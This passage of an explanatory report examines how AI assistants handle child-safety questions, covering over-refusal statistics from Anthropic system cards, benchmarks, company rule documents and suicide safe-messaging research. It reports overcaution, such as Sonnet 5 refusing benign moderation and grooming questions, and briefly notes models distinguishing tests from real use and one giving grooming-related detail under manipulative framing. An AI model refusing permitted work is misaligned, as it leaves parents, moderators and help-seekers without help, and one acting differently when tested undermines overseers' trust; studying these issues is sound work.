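Neither rate is informative alone, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect harmless response rate. Matched prompts also help show whether the model reacts to a question's purpose or only to its wording.

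Each rate should come with a margin of error, because another sample of prompts would give a slightly different result. The usual 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the rate and n is the number of replies. If a model refuses 5 of 500 benign prompts, its over-refusal rate is 1%, with a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. Detecting small differences between good models therefore requires very large tests. Telling a true rate of 0.2% from one of 0.4% would take about 11,700 replies from each model, by the formula used earlier for treatment trials.

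### Public benchmarks

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, made this kind of test popular. It has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, many because of an innocent double meaning, as in the earlier example of killing a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with about 80,000 prompts, which language models made by rewriting harmful requests so that they still sound harmful but are meant to be safe. The researchers tested 32 models, and those that were better at refusing harmful prompts generally refused more of the safe ones too.

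Rewriting prompts by machine takes little effort, but some of the rewritten prompts may be unsafe, and a model that rightly refuses one loses marks. Public prompts can also end up in training data. Most of the models in these early tests are now out of date, so their scores are little help in choosing an assistant today.

Health-ORSC-Bench, from January 2026, measures both over-refusal and safe completion on 31,920 health prompts. The safe-completion score matters for requests like the moderator's, because a test that counts only refusals gives a lecture on the gravity of abuse the same mark as a useful partial answer. This way of scoring would also suit the troubled adult's question, which is partly about health, but a good score on general health prompts is weak evidence that an assistant would answer his question well.

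Scores also depend on how hard the prompts are. Every Claude model in the next table answered more than 98% of Anthropic's benign questions, while Kim and Kim's small models answered a far smaller share of theirs. Much of that gap reflects better models, but some may reflect easier questions.

### Child-safety results for Claude

With each major Claude model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on what the model can do and how safely it behaves. The *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the benign prompts in its tests as "sensitive in subject matter but appropriate to answer". The tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, including English, French, Hindi and Korean, and Anthropic gives separate results for child safety.

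The table shows results on Claude.ai, where Anthropic's own system prompt applies. The first four rows come from the Sonnet 5 card. The Opus 5 figures come from that model's *System Card* (Anthropic, July 2026), and Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 figures in September. The last column gives the share of long conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout while a simulated user tried to steer it towards harm.

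| Model | Benign prompts refused | Refusals per 100,000 benign questions | Harmless response rate | Appropriate in long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.69% (± 0.28) | 690 | 99.96% | 85% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.38% (± 0.18) | 380 | 100% | 96% |
| Fable 5 | 0.12% (± 0.15) | 120 | 100% | 96% |
| Sonnet 5 | 1.35% (± 0.37) | 1,350 | 99.89% | 96% |
| Opus 5 | 0.19% (± 0.17) | 190 | 100% | 99% |
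| Fable 5.1 | 0.17% (± 0.17) | 170 | 99.98% | 100% |

Sonnet 5 would refuse about 1,350 of every 100,000 benign questions like those in the test (980 to 1,720 allowing for the margin of error), while Fable 5 would refuse about 120. Sonnet 5's extra caution did not make it safer. Fable 5 assisted with none of the harmful requests and Sonnet 5 assisted with about 0.11%, a difference too small to rank the two models on harm. A model can therefore refuse nearly all harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones.

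Anthropic says Sonnet 5 was too cautious with content moderation requests, among others, but gives no separate refusal rate for them. That rate could be much higher than the overall 1.35% for benign prompts. If moderators' questions made up a tenth of the benign prompts and half of the refusals (both figures are invented), Sonnet 5 would refuse about 6.8% of their questions and 0.75% of everyone else's. At that rate, a moderator who uses the assistant all day would often be refused.

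Across all 16 policy areas on Claude.ai, Sonnet 5 refused 1.54% of benign prompts, Opus 5 refused 0.47% and Fable 5.1 refused 0.34%. All three refused a smaller share of benign prompts on child safety. They also assisted with harmful requests less often on child safety than across all areas. For Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, the harmless response rate was 99.90% for child safety and 94.67% overall. Much of that gap comes from answers about illegal drugs.

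Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model's child-safety results as comparable to those of Opus 5 and says that it rarely over-refused benign requests in general. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the Fable 5.1 figures are for the previous version.

### What the system prompt changes

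Anthropic also runs the tests without a system prompt, through the API that other companies use to build Claude into their own products. Comparing the two sets of results gives a rough idea of what the prompt does.

| Model | Benign prompts refused, without and with the prompt | Change per 100,000 benign questions | Appropriate in long conversations, without and with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
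| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.36%, 0.69% | 330 more refusals | 92%, 85% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.44%, 0.38% | 60 fewer | 89%, 96% |
| Fable 5 | 0%, 0.12% | 120 more | 88%, 96% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.63%, 1.35% | 720 more | 88%, 96% |
| Opus 5 | 0.15%, 0.19% | 40 more | 86%, 99% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0%, 0.17% | 170 more | 84%, 100% |

The prompt roughly doubled Sonnet 5's refusals of benign questions, more than the margins of error can explain. The changes for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are well within the margins of error. In long conversations, every model did better with the prompt except Sonnet 4.6, which did worse.

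In the long conversations, Anthropic's policy experts write a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. Graders then apply child safety criteria. Most of Sonnet 5's failures without the system prompt were replies that the experts considered less than ideal but not actively harmful. Occasionally, though, a harmless framing led the model to give information related to grooming.

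The system prompt therefore made Sonnet 5 more reliable with manipulative users but somewhat less helpful to honest ones. Opus 5 improved more in long conversations with almost no measurable loss of helpfulness, which suggests that the trade-off can be avoided. These results may not hold in other companies' apps, which have their own system prompts. Anthropic encourages app developers to add safeguards, and a badly written prompt could cause far more refusals than Anthropic's.

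### How firm are such small numbers?

Anthropic reported Fable 5's over-refusal rate on Claude.ai as 0.12% in the June and July cards, but as 0.45% in September, almost four times as high. It attributes differences between cards to routine updates of its tests.

Anthropic does not state how many child-safety prompts it uses, but the margins of error allow an estimate. Its election test has 300 benign prompts, and Anthropic reports a single refusal by Opus 5 on Claude.ai as 0.33% with a margin of 0.66 points, which matches the 95% interval above. If the child-safety margins are calculated the same way, Fable 5's results are based on about 2,000 replies. The rate of 0.12% would then be two or three refusals, and 0.45% would be about nine. A change of that size could be due to chance, even without an update to the test.

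By the same estimate, Fable 5.1 refused about four benign prompts and Opus 5 about five, a difference too small to justify ranking one above the other. Sonnet 5 refused about 50 of roughly 3,700, which is clearly worse than the others, even using the higher figure for Fable 5.

A model that refuses none of the n prompts in a test could still have a true refusal rate as high as about 3 ÷ n (a rule of thumb for a 95% limit). With 2,000 replies, that is 0.15%, or 150 refusals per 100,000 questions. The same limit applies to the rate of harmful replies when a test finds none.

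The true margins of error may be wider still, because the replies may not be independent. If Anthropic translated each question into all seven languages, the 2,000 replies would come from fewer than 300 different questions, and a model that refuses a question in French is more likely to refuse it in Russian too.

Anthropic (2026) also publishes short summaries for general readers in its Transparency Hub, where it describes Opus 5's refusals of benign child-safety prompts as "near-zero". That is a fair description of the test result, but a rate of 0.19% would still mean 190 refusals per 100,000 questions, and a company with very many users could reach that number quickly.

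### Who decides that a question is benign?

Before an over-refusal test, someone has to sort the prompts into benign and harmful, and specialists can disagree about where the line is. When asked to research how offenders groom children, Opus 5 assumed that the user meant well and gave detailed findings, presented as information for prevention. Anthropic acknowledges that the information is generally available but thinks a better reply would have given less detail while the user's intent was unclear. The model refused later in the conversation, once bad intent became clearer.

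Fable 5.1 behaved similarly in some long conversations. This time, Anthropic concluded that the replies would not meaningfully help offenders, because literature on protecting children from grooming is just as detailed. Anthropic still recommends that developers use their system prompts to reduce such replies.

A teacher preparing a training session might want this kind of reply. A test that marks it as a failure is right if the reply comes closer to a usable plan, but pushes the developer towards over-refusal if the reply adds almost nothing to a public leaflet. Readers can't judge which is the case without seeing the replies, and an overall score hides the disagreement.

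Anthropic separately tests prompts whose context is ambiguous. It reports that Sonnet 5 did well on these for child safety, but its table of child-safety rates covers only the clearly harmful and clearly benign prompts. Many real questions are ambiguous. For example, the troubled adult says he has never acted on his attraction, but nobody can check. A specialist might reasonably classify his question as either benign or ambiguous, and if it is classified as ambiguous, the published over-refusal rate does not cover it.

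### What the rates leave out

The cards do not report how many of the benign prompts come from help-seekers. If none do, the results do not measure how Claude treats them. If only a few do, the overall refusal rate could be low even if Claude often refuses them. For example, if 1% of the benign prompts came from help-seekers, Fable 5.1 could refuse 17% of those and still have an overall rate of 0.17%, provided it answered everyone else. Sonnet 5 could refuse all of them and still be within its overall rate of 1.35%. Nothing suggests that either model does this, but the published rates do not rule it out.

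**Deflections.** Anthropic counts benign prompts where the model "declined to engage". Replying to the worried parent with only a hotline number might count as engagement, though it would fail under Reflection's stricter scoring. If an assistant refuses 2 of 1,000 benign questions and deflects another 40, its over-refusal rate is 0.2% when only refusals count and 4.2% when deflections count too.

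A lecture can also put people off. In a separate audit of Sonnet 5's behaviour, Anthropic found that the model gave slightly more replies with an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing tone than the previous Sonnet model did. The audit was not specifically about child safety, but a reply that gives a help-seeker a clinic's address after a stern warning may count as an answer even if the person never goes.

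**Mistakes by the judge.** A judge sometimes takes an answer for a refusal, or the reverse. The rate that testers observe is:

observed rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f

Here r is the true over-refusal rate, s is the share of real refusals that the judge catches, and f is the share of real answers that it wrongly marks as refusals. Suppose the judge is very good, with s at 90% and f at 0.1%. A true rate of 1.35% would appear as 1.31%, which is close enough, but a true rate of 0.12% would appear as 0.21%, and almost half of those apparent refusals would be errors. So for models that rarely over-refuse, the judge's errors can add about as much to the measured rate as real refusals do. Anthropic's child-safety tables do not include an error rate for the judge.

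Anthropic's benign-prompt and long-conversation tests don't measure how often a model stops helping an honest user partway through a long conversation. A survivor may take ten messages to reach her question, and a man seeking help for his attraction to children may begin with his anxiety and mention the attraction only later. The benign prompts are single messages. The long conversations feature a user who wants something harmful, so a model that became suspicious too easily would probably do well in them.

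Anthropic ran these tests without the extra protections it uses in its products, such as programs that check conversations as they happen. The figures above don't include anything those protections would block, so users could see more refusals than the system card reports.

**Behaviour outside the test.** According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 seems largely able to tell a test from real use, though the company has so far found that this has only modest effects on the model's behaviour. Real messages also differ from test prompts, because specialists tend to write clear questions, while a frightened person may type half a sentence with no explanation or use a crude word because they know no other.

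### Tests that reward refusal

The child-safety tests MinorBench and KIDBench measure how assistants reply to children, not over-refusal, and they may count a refusal as a success. That makes sense for much of what they test. An assistant for ten-year-olds, for example, should decline to write pornography, and it need not treat the request as if it came from an adult.

A high score on a test like MinorBench does not prove that an assistant is good at child protection. Explicit child-safety instructions make most models refuse more of MinorBench's requests, so a developer who looked only at the score would keep making the instructions stricter. Eventually, the assistant might refuse to answer a child who asks whether a coach is allowed to keep a secret with her. This is one of the most important questions in preventing child abuse, and she could learn from a refusal that it is shameful to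 ask.

CAREBench also rewards a model that refuses everything. Any of these tests would be more informative alongside benign questions of the same kind. For an assistant that children use, those would include questions in children's own words about bodies, secrets, online friends and whom to tell. Anthropic's over-refusal rates are a poor substitute because Claude.ai is open only to adults and Anthropic requires companies that serve minors to add their own safeguards.

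### Comparing assistants from different companies

An over-refusal rate from Anthropic's tests can be compared directly with one from OpenAI, Google or xAI only if both companies used the same prompts and judged the replies in the same way. If one company tested simple, benign questions from parents and another tested difficult but benign requests from moderators, the first could report a much lower rate with a worse model. Even Anthropic's own figures for Fable 5 changed between July and September.

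*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research organization Simula, compares that system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers assessed how open and checkable the reports are but did not test the models.

An independent tester could learn more by sending the same benign questions to every major assistant. Publishing most of them would carry little risk, because questions from worried parents and teachers contain nothing an offender could use. The tester would need to keep some private so that developers could not train on all of them. It would also need to label deflections separately from refusals.

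The results would be most useful if they gave a separate refusal rate for each kind of asker. If an assistant refuses about 2% of moderators' questions, measuring that rate to within one percentage point would take roughly 750 replies. Covering ten groups, from parents to people who have offended and are seeking help, would take about 7,500 replies per assistant, less than a quarter of the number of prompts in Health-ORSC-Bench.

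## What do AI companies' written rules tell their models to do?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid sexual content about children, and none of them tells its models to refuse questions about preventing abuse. Their published rules contain much less about people who want help not to offend, so a model that receives a message from such a person has to rely on general guidance about context and harm.

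AI companies publish two kinds of document. One describes how the model should behave, and the developer can train the model on it. OpenAI calls this the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls it a constitution. The other is a usage policy, which binds customers, who can lose their accounts for breaking it. A usage policy can ban grooming without settling what a model should do when a parent asks about grooming.

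### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant professional norms. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how a model should use the rest of a conversation to work out what someone wants. OpenAI wants models to show good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

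The firmest rules barely changed. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the same "red lines" and essentially the same order of authority. In the version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier, one red line rules out any use of its models to facilitate child abuse, including the creation of CSAM. That version has five levels of authority, and an instruction at a higher level overrides one at a lower level:

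1. Root rules come only from the Model Spec and its detailed policies, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
2. System rules come from OpenAI and can vary with the product or the user's age.
3. Developer instructions come from the company that builds an app on the model.
4. User instructions come from the person in the conversation.
5. Guidelines are defaults that the context alone can override.

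The rule on sexual content involving minors is at the root level. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* says this was the only type of content that the February 2025 version prohibited outright. Under that rule, a model can't even transform material that the user supplies, such as by translating a sexual story about a child. The 2025 rule applies in fiction, medicine and education. It allows factual discussion without graphic detail, and its examples include sex education and a user's account of their own abuse, but not an adult who fears that he might offend.

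OpenAI has treated needless refusals as mistakes since it introduced the Spec in 2024. One of its original examples was a shopkeeper who asked about common shoplifting methods so he could watch for them. The ideal reply listed some, and the bad reply was "I can't help with that." A thief could learn from the same list, so the example resembles the parent's question about grooming, although shoplifting does far less harm. In February 2025, OpenAI said the Spec covers all the reasons it intends a model to have for refusing. A model that refused the parent merely because the subject is disturbing would therefore depart from the Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company also changed its refusal guidance in September 2025 to favour safe completion.

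Developers can still make a model much more restrictive. OpenAI gives them a lot of freedom and trusts that apps with excessive rules will lose customers. A homework helper probably wouldn't, because the school chooses the app and a pupil who wants to talk about abuse by her uncle can't switch to another one.

The 2025 text also tells a model to default to inaction when two root rules conflict. A prevention question should rarely create such a conflict, because most root rules are prohibitions and a model can obey several prohibitions at once. If one did, inaction would be a poor default for a user whose neighbor's child is in danger.

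Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many examples added in October 2026 have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. That would be a serious weakness for child protection. Most people can agree that a model should answer a parent's questions about preventing abuse and refuse a request for CSAM, but they are less likely to agree on how much detail to give a moderator about the way offenders write.

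### Teenagers

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles to its Model Spec for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments: put safety first, encourage support offline, treat teenagers as teenagers, and be open about what they can expect. It tells models to take extra care with subjects such as sexualized roleplay, explicit content and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. Models should refuse to help conceal harm and, when a risk is credible, encourage the teenager to involve parents, guardians, other trusted adults or professionals.

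These principles suit a 14-year-old who asks whether a coach may keep a secret with her. They work less well if her father is hurting her, because a model that follows the general advice too literally could tell her to go to him for help. The wording allows a better reply, since "trusted adults" can mean a teacher or a doctor, but the model has to account for the danger at home.

The principles can also affect adults. When OpenAI announced them, it was starting to estimate users' ages and planned to give the teenage version to anyone whose age was uncertain. An adult survivor, or a man worried about his attraction to children, might then receive replies written for a minor until they verified their age. Many people seeking help want to stay anonymous, so some would probably leave instead.

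### OpenAI's usage policies

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid anyone to use its services to "cause, enable, facilitate, support, or encourage" the sexual abuse, exploitation or sexualization of anyone under 18. They specifically ban CSAM, grooming and sexual blackmail. When OpenAI finds apparent CSAM or signs of related abuse, it alerts the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States.

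The policies do not name prevention, education or help-seeking as permitted uses. This does not make the parent's question a violation, because customers don't need permission for uses the policies never banned. But the omission could still matter to a cautious developer, who has a list of things to block but no list of things to protect.

Some rules written for other purposes may also affect this subject:

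- Nobody may use the services to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on personal traits. That seems to rule out an estimate of how likely a man is to abuse a child when the only thing known about him is his attraction to children. A model could still explain what research has found about such men in general.
- The policies ban "unsolicited safety testing". An outside researcher who sends harmful prompts to measure a model's refusals might need OpenAI's agreement first. Sending only benign questions seems less likely to count, but the policies do not define the phrase.
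- OpenAI may grant individual partners exceptions to some restrictions if they have suitable safeguards. A child-protection organization could ask for one, but a single teacher or therapist probably would not.

OpenAI's guide for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, includes both useful and risky measures. It recommends directing children to services that can help remove sexual images of them. It also says developers should consider "prevention-focused blocking or refusals" for keywords and web addresses linked to CSAM once they have the basics in place. A keyword block can stop a search for abusive images, but it could also stop someone who has found such images on a partner's laptop and wants to know what to do. The guide does not explain how to distinguish between these users.

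### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. It mainly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, which Anthropic calls hard constraints. One of them forbids Claude to generate CSAM. Claude should not weigh this rule against possible benefits, and should keep to it even when a user offers an argument that Claude can't immediately answer.

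The hard constraints apply to flagrant cases, in which Claude knows it would be doing something forbidden or thinks it quite likely. Anthropic leaves less certain cases to Claude's judgment. The constraints limit only Claude's own actions, so the ban on generating CSAM does not require Claude to investigate every mention of child abuse.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude states that refusing has downsides and that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe. The faults it tells Claude to avoid include assuming bad intent on thin evidence, adding needless warnings and lecturing people who did not ask for moral advice. If Claude does decline, it can often help with part of the task or suggest a safer route.

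For borderline requests, the constitution recommends imagining everyone who might send the same message and choosing the reply that would work best for the whole group. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm, because the answer would barely help them. This is the same reasoning as the earlier cost-benefit formula, but without numbers for the risk or the benefit.

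The constitution also sets minimum protections that developers can't remove. Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. If a pupil told a chatbot limited to homework help that her uncle was abusing her, she would at least learn that she needs to tell someone else.

Anthropic's usage policy covers child safety separately. It prohibits grooming, the sexualization of minors, and CSAM, including AI-generated CSAM. Like OpenAI's policy, it is a list of prohibited uses, so it offers little guidance on which questions about abuse a model should answer.

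### Google's published policies

Google's rules for Gemini are much shorter. Under its guidelines for the Gemini app, the model should not produce content that exploits or sexualizes children. Google's separate policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans content that relates to child sexual abuse or exploitation, which, read literally, would include a leaflet on the warning signs of abuse.

Google avoids this result by reserving the right to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit clearly outweighs the harm. A teacher's lesson plan easily fits the educational exception. A request for treatment is harder to place because it fits none of the four purposes, though preventing abuse is an obvious public benefit. The exceptions are also at Google's discretion, so a user can't count on one.

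| Document | What is fixed | What is left to judgment | Does it name prevention, education or help-seeking as allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | No sexual content involving minors; no help with child abuse | The user's likely purpose; how much detail to give | Sex education and survivors' accounts in the 2025 text, but not help for people who fear offending |
| OpenAI's teen principles | No sexualized roleplay; no help to conceal harm | Which adult a teenager can trust | Support from adults and professionals, in general terms |
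| OpenAI's usage policies | No CSAM, grooming or sexualization of minors | Exceptions for approved partners | No |
| Anthropic's constitution | No CSAM | Nearly every other request about child abuse | Not as a category, though it counts needless refusals as harmful |
| Anthropic's usage policy | No CSAM, grooming or sexualization of minors | How to treat discussion of abuse | No |
| Google's policies | No content that exploits or sexualizes children | Exceptions with a public benefit | Education in general, but not help-seeking |

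### The moderator's question

The moderator wants help writing a policy for reviewers on messages that sexualize children. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should help, because such a policy helps prevent abuse and contains no sexual content. OpenAI also recommends that developers write clear rules against child exploitation, as she is doing.

If the moderator pasted in a sexual message about a child, written in Portuguese, and asked for an English translation, the 2025 Spec would require the model to refuse. The ban on transforming supplied material applies even though her purpose is good, so she would have to get the translation from a colleague. The model could still label the message as a violation, since a label isn't sexual content, and OpenAI offers developers a separate tool that scores text for sexual content involving minors.

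The rules don't specify how detailed the policy's examples can be before they start to help offenders. Newsroom America's summary of the new Spec mentions weighing foreseeable consequences and reading context, which suggests describing types of message without writing samples. But two reasonable people could follow that guidance and disagree about how much detail to allow.

Anthropic's constitution supports a similar answer for a different reason. Most people who might send the moderator's message work in safety or want to, and a sensible policy gives the rest very little they could misuse, so Claude should write the policy. Even so, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, which it released after the constitution, was too cautious with content moderation requests. Google's rules do not mention moderation, though their exception for public benefit could easily cover it.

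### The troubled adult's question

The troubled adult says he is attracted to children, has never acted on it and wants to know where to find help. None of the three companies' rules forbid answering him, because he hasn't asked for sexual content and naming a clinic does not facilitate abuse.

OpenAI's text gives some support for answering. One of OpenAI's 2025 principles for ChatGPT is that people should have easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information", and the details of a confidential helpline seem to qualify. The October 2026 update adds care for the circumstances of the people affected, which would include the man and any children he might harm. OpenAI also removed older wording about kindness and love of humanity, which it treated as guidance on style. Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake. The tone of an answer may affect whether a man who expects disgust reads as far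 as the helpline's number.

These documents do not specify whether a user's attraction to children is itself a sign of bad intent. A model could treat a message disclosing that attraction as a request for health care or as a sign that the user is dangerous, and could justify either reading by the duty to minimize harm. OpenAI now shows warnings to people who seem to be looking for CSAM, but its usage policies do not explain how its systems should distinguish them from people seeking treatment.

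Anthropic's exercise gives a clearer result here, which is that Claude should answer everyone who sends this message. Some of them will have lied about never offending, but a list of treatment services would not help them abuse a child. Claude therefore doesn't have to decide whether this particular man is telling the truth.

The answer becomes less certain if he adds, "I live with my girlfriend and her son." He still needs treatment, but a particular child may now be at risk. The general rules on harm tell a model to take that seriously, but they don't specify whether it should ask about the boy first, give the helpline first, or do both in one reply.

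If a 16-year-old sent the same message, the model should encourage him to involve a parent or another trusted adult, under OpenAI's teen principles. That might help, but it might also frighten him off if he most fears his parents finding out.

### Looking for unclear rules

Researchers can search for such gaps systematically. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started with a list of more than 3,000 values that a model might express in its replies. They paired values and had language models write requests for which no reply could fully satisfy both. For example, a request about child abuse might create a conflict between sharing information freely and being cautious. The researchers also made versions that leaned towards one value or the other.

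The researchers sent the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each reply favoured each value. The models' scores differed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

To illustrate the method, suppose six models answer the moderator, and each reply gets a score from 0 (refuses) to 6 (helps fully).

| Scores | Standard deviation | What it suggests |
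|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 5, 1, 0, 0 | 2.7 | The models read their rules very differently |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 0.4 | The models agree and help |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | The models agree and all refuse her |

Disagreement between different companies' models is weak evidence that a rule is unclear, because the companies have different rules. A stronger test checked five OpenAI models against the same Model Spec. The five models were 5 to 13 times as likely to all break the Spec on requests that caused high disagreement as on other requests. However, the AI judges that identified violations agreed with one another only moderately. Some of their disagreement is also evidence of unclear rules, since a rule that three careful judges interpret differently is probably hard for a model to follow.

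The method also revealed refusals that looked mistaken, including one about child grooming. No company's rules forbid discussing grooming, so a refusal like this can come from the model's training even when the written rules favor answering. Adding another sentence about helpfulness to the Spec might not fix it. The developer may need training examples in which a model answers a question about grooming well.

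The method can miss a mistake that every model makes, as the last row of the invented table shows. If all twelve models refused to help the troubled adult, the method would have no disagreement to detect. The models in the paper are also more than a year old, so their individual scores are a poor guide to current assistants.

### Firm rules or judgment?

OpenAI argues that a model is more predictable when it follows written defaults than when it works everything out from broad principles in each conversation. In March 2026, OpenAI also defended its chain of command, saying it respects human autonomy even when some people dislike a particular result. On this view, benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and a model should not pursue it on its own by deciding which instructions are worth obeying.

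Predictability is especially valuable to someone seeking help, because he can't safely test how an assistant will react. To ask the question, he has to make the admission he is afraid to make. If a company published a promise that its assistant would answer him, he would have some idea of what to expect before he typed anything, which guidance to use good judgment can't give him.

Judgment also varies between models. Anthropic released both Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 after the new constitution, yet on Claude.ai Sonnet 5 refused benign child-safety questions about seven times as often as Opus 5. Differences in training may explain most of that gap. Still, it is hard to hold a company to a standard if it could claim that both models meet it.

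Firm rules also have drawbacks. The moderator who can't get a translation loses time, which could matter if the message is part of a conversation with a real child. But if a company made an exception for moderators, offenders could claim to be moderators to get abusive stories translated. The firm ban is probably right here because the moderator has other ways to get the translation. The same reasoning would not justify a ban on discussing grooming, which would hurt parents and teachers far more than it would hinder offenders.

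Anthropic also argues for judgment on the grounds that training on a narrow rule can affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. A model that always recommends professional help, even when this doesn't help the person, may learn to protect itself instead of caring about the user. If that is right, a rule such as "always give a helpline number" could make a model worse at answering the parent. Nobody has published a test of this for child-protection questions.

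Almost all the firm rules in these documents forbid something, but a firm rule can also require an answer. OpenAI or Google could add a worked example in which an adult asks for help to avoid offending and the model tells him where to find it. In OpenAI's system, the level of that rule would matter as much as its wording. If it were a guideline, any developer could override it by telling the model to avoid the subject. At root level, it would apply in every app, including a bank's customer service chatbot, which has no reason to discuss treatment at length but could still name a helpline.

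## How is safe-messaging guidance written?

Safe-messaging guidance is written advice on how to talk about a dangerous subject in a way that protects people. Company rules leave much of an answer's wording to the model's judgment, but people in other fields have spent decades developing this kind of advice. The oldest guidance is on suicide, and researchers have tested some of it. People writing guidance on child sexual abuse can follow the same steps, but they have much less evidence to start from.

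### Two findings about suicide

Some news reports about suicide lead to more deaths. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined studies that compared suicide rates before and after media reports. Suicides rose by 13% on average in the weeks after reports of a celebrity's suicide (95% confidence interval 8 to 18%). When the reports included the method, deaths by the same method rose by 30% (18 to 44%). Researchers call this rise in suicides the Werther effect, after the hero of a Goethe novel, whose suicide readers reportedly copied.

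General reporting on suicide had no clear effect, so the danger seems to come from certain kinds of reports rather than from mentioning the subject. But the studies were not experiments, and the researchers found signs that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones.

The other finding, called the Papageno effect, is that stories about people who survive a suicidal crisis may protect others. It is named after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who plans to kill himself until others remind him of alternatives. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) pooled randomized trials that compared such stories with material unrelated to suicide. Across six trials with 569 vulnerable people, those who saw a story of recovery had slightly fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards (a difference of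 0.22 standard deviations). This means a random person from the story group would have fewer suicidal thoughts than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the stories had no effect. The trials found no clear effect on attitudes to seeking help, and they did not measure deaths.

### From findings to rules

The World Health Organization (WHO) first published advice for journalists in 2000. The fourth and current version, WHO's *Preventing suicide* (2023), has 14 recommendations, most of them with reasons. Two suicide prevention specialists led the work, and dozens of researchers, journalists and charity staff reviewed it. Several of the recommendations could also apply to an AI assistant:

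- Say where to find help, preferably at the start. Name only a few services, because a long list can overwhelm people, and check the contact details regularly.
- State the facts without repeating myths, because people tend to remember the myth instead of the correction.
- Leave out the method and the place, because vulnerable readers may copy them.
- Don't sensationalize, romanticize or normalize suicide.
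- Don't reduce a suicide to a single cause.

Some groups write their rules with the Delphi method, in which experts rate draft statements separately, see how the whole group rated them, and then rate the disputed ones again. Robinson, Thorn and colleagues (2023), in *#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online*, used it to update Australian advice on how young people can discuss suicide and self-harm on social media:

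1. The researchers collected statements from 149 academic articles, 52 other documents, and discussions with young people, officials and social media companies.
2. They turned these into 427 possible rules, each recommending one clear action.
3. Two panels rated the rules. One had 29 suicide prevention professionals, and the other had 74 young people, most of whom had experienced self-harm or suicidal thoughts themselves.
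4. The panels rated a second list of 118 items, which included rules they had not agreed on and new suggestions from panel members.
5. The final guidelines contained 191 items.

In *Developing Language and Image Use Guidance for Communicating About Suicide*, Paton, Peprah and colleagues (2026) counted the votes of three panels (professional communicators, mental health workers, and people with personal experience) separately so that a larger panel could not outvote a smaller one. A statement normally needed the support of more than 80% of each panel, though the researchers could accept one with more than 70% after rewording it. The panels endorsed 70 of 106 statements. Particular words were harder to settle, and the researchers removed some statements about terminology because those statements needed wider consultation.

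The Delphi method measures agreement among panelists, so a rule that every panel supports may still have no effect on readers. But panelists with personal experience can point out when a phrase sounds like an accusation, which a researcher without that experience might miss.

### Does following the rules save lives?

Media guidelines on suicide improve some aspects of reporting, but it is uncertain whether they prevent suicides. Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*. After guidelines came out, reports were 56% more likely to educate readers with accurate facts, 33% more likely to leave out the method, and 16% more likely to avoid a simplistic explanation. The evidence was less clear for the other ten rules studied. Reports seemed over three times as likely to say where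 to find help, but the confidence interval ran from a slight fall to a thirteenfold rise.

Only three of the studies measured suicide deaths. Their pooled estimate was a 3% fall, with a confidence interval from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. All 15 studies compared periods before and after the guidelines, so other changes could explain the results.

The best-known success comes from Vienna, where specialists gave newspapers guidelines in 1987 after several years of rising suicides on the subway. According to *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, suicides and attempts there fell from 19 in the first half of that year to 3 in the second and stayed low for years. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, because unusually high numbers often drop back. The lasting decline is harder to explain this way, but the review concludes that nobody can confirm the cause.

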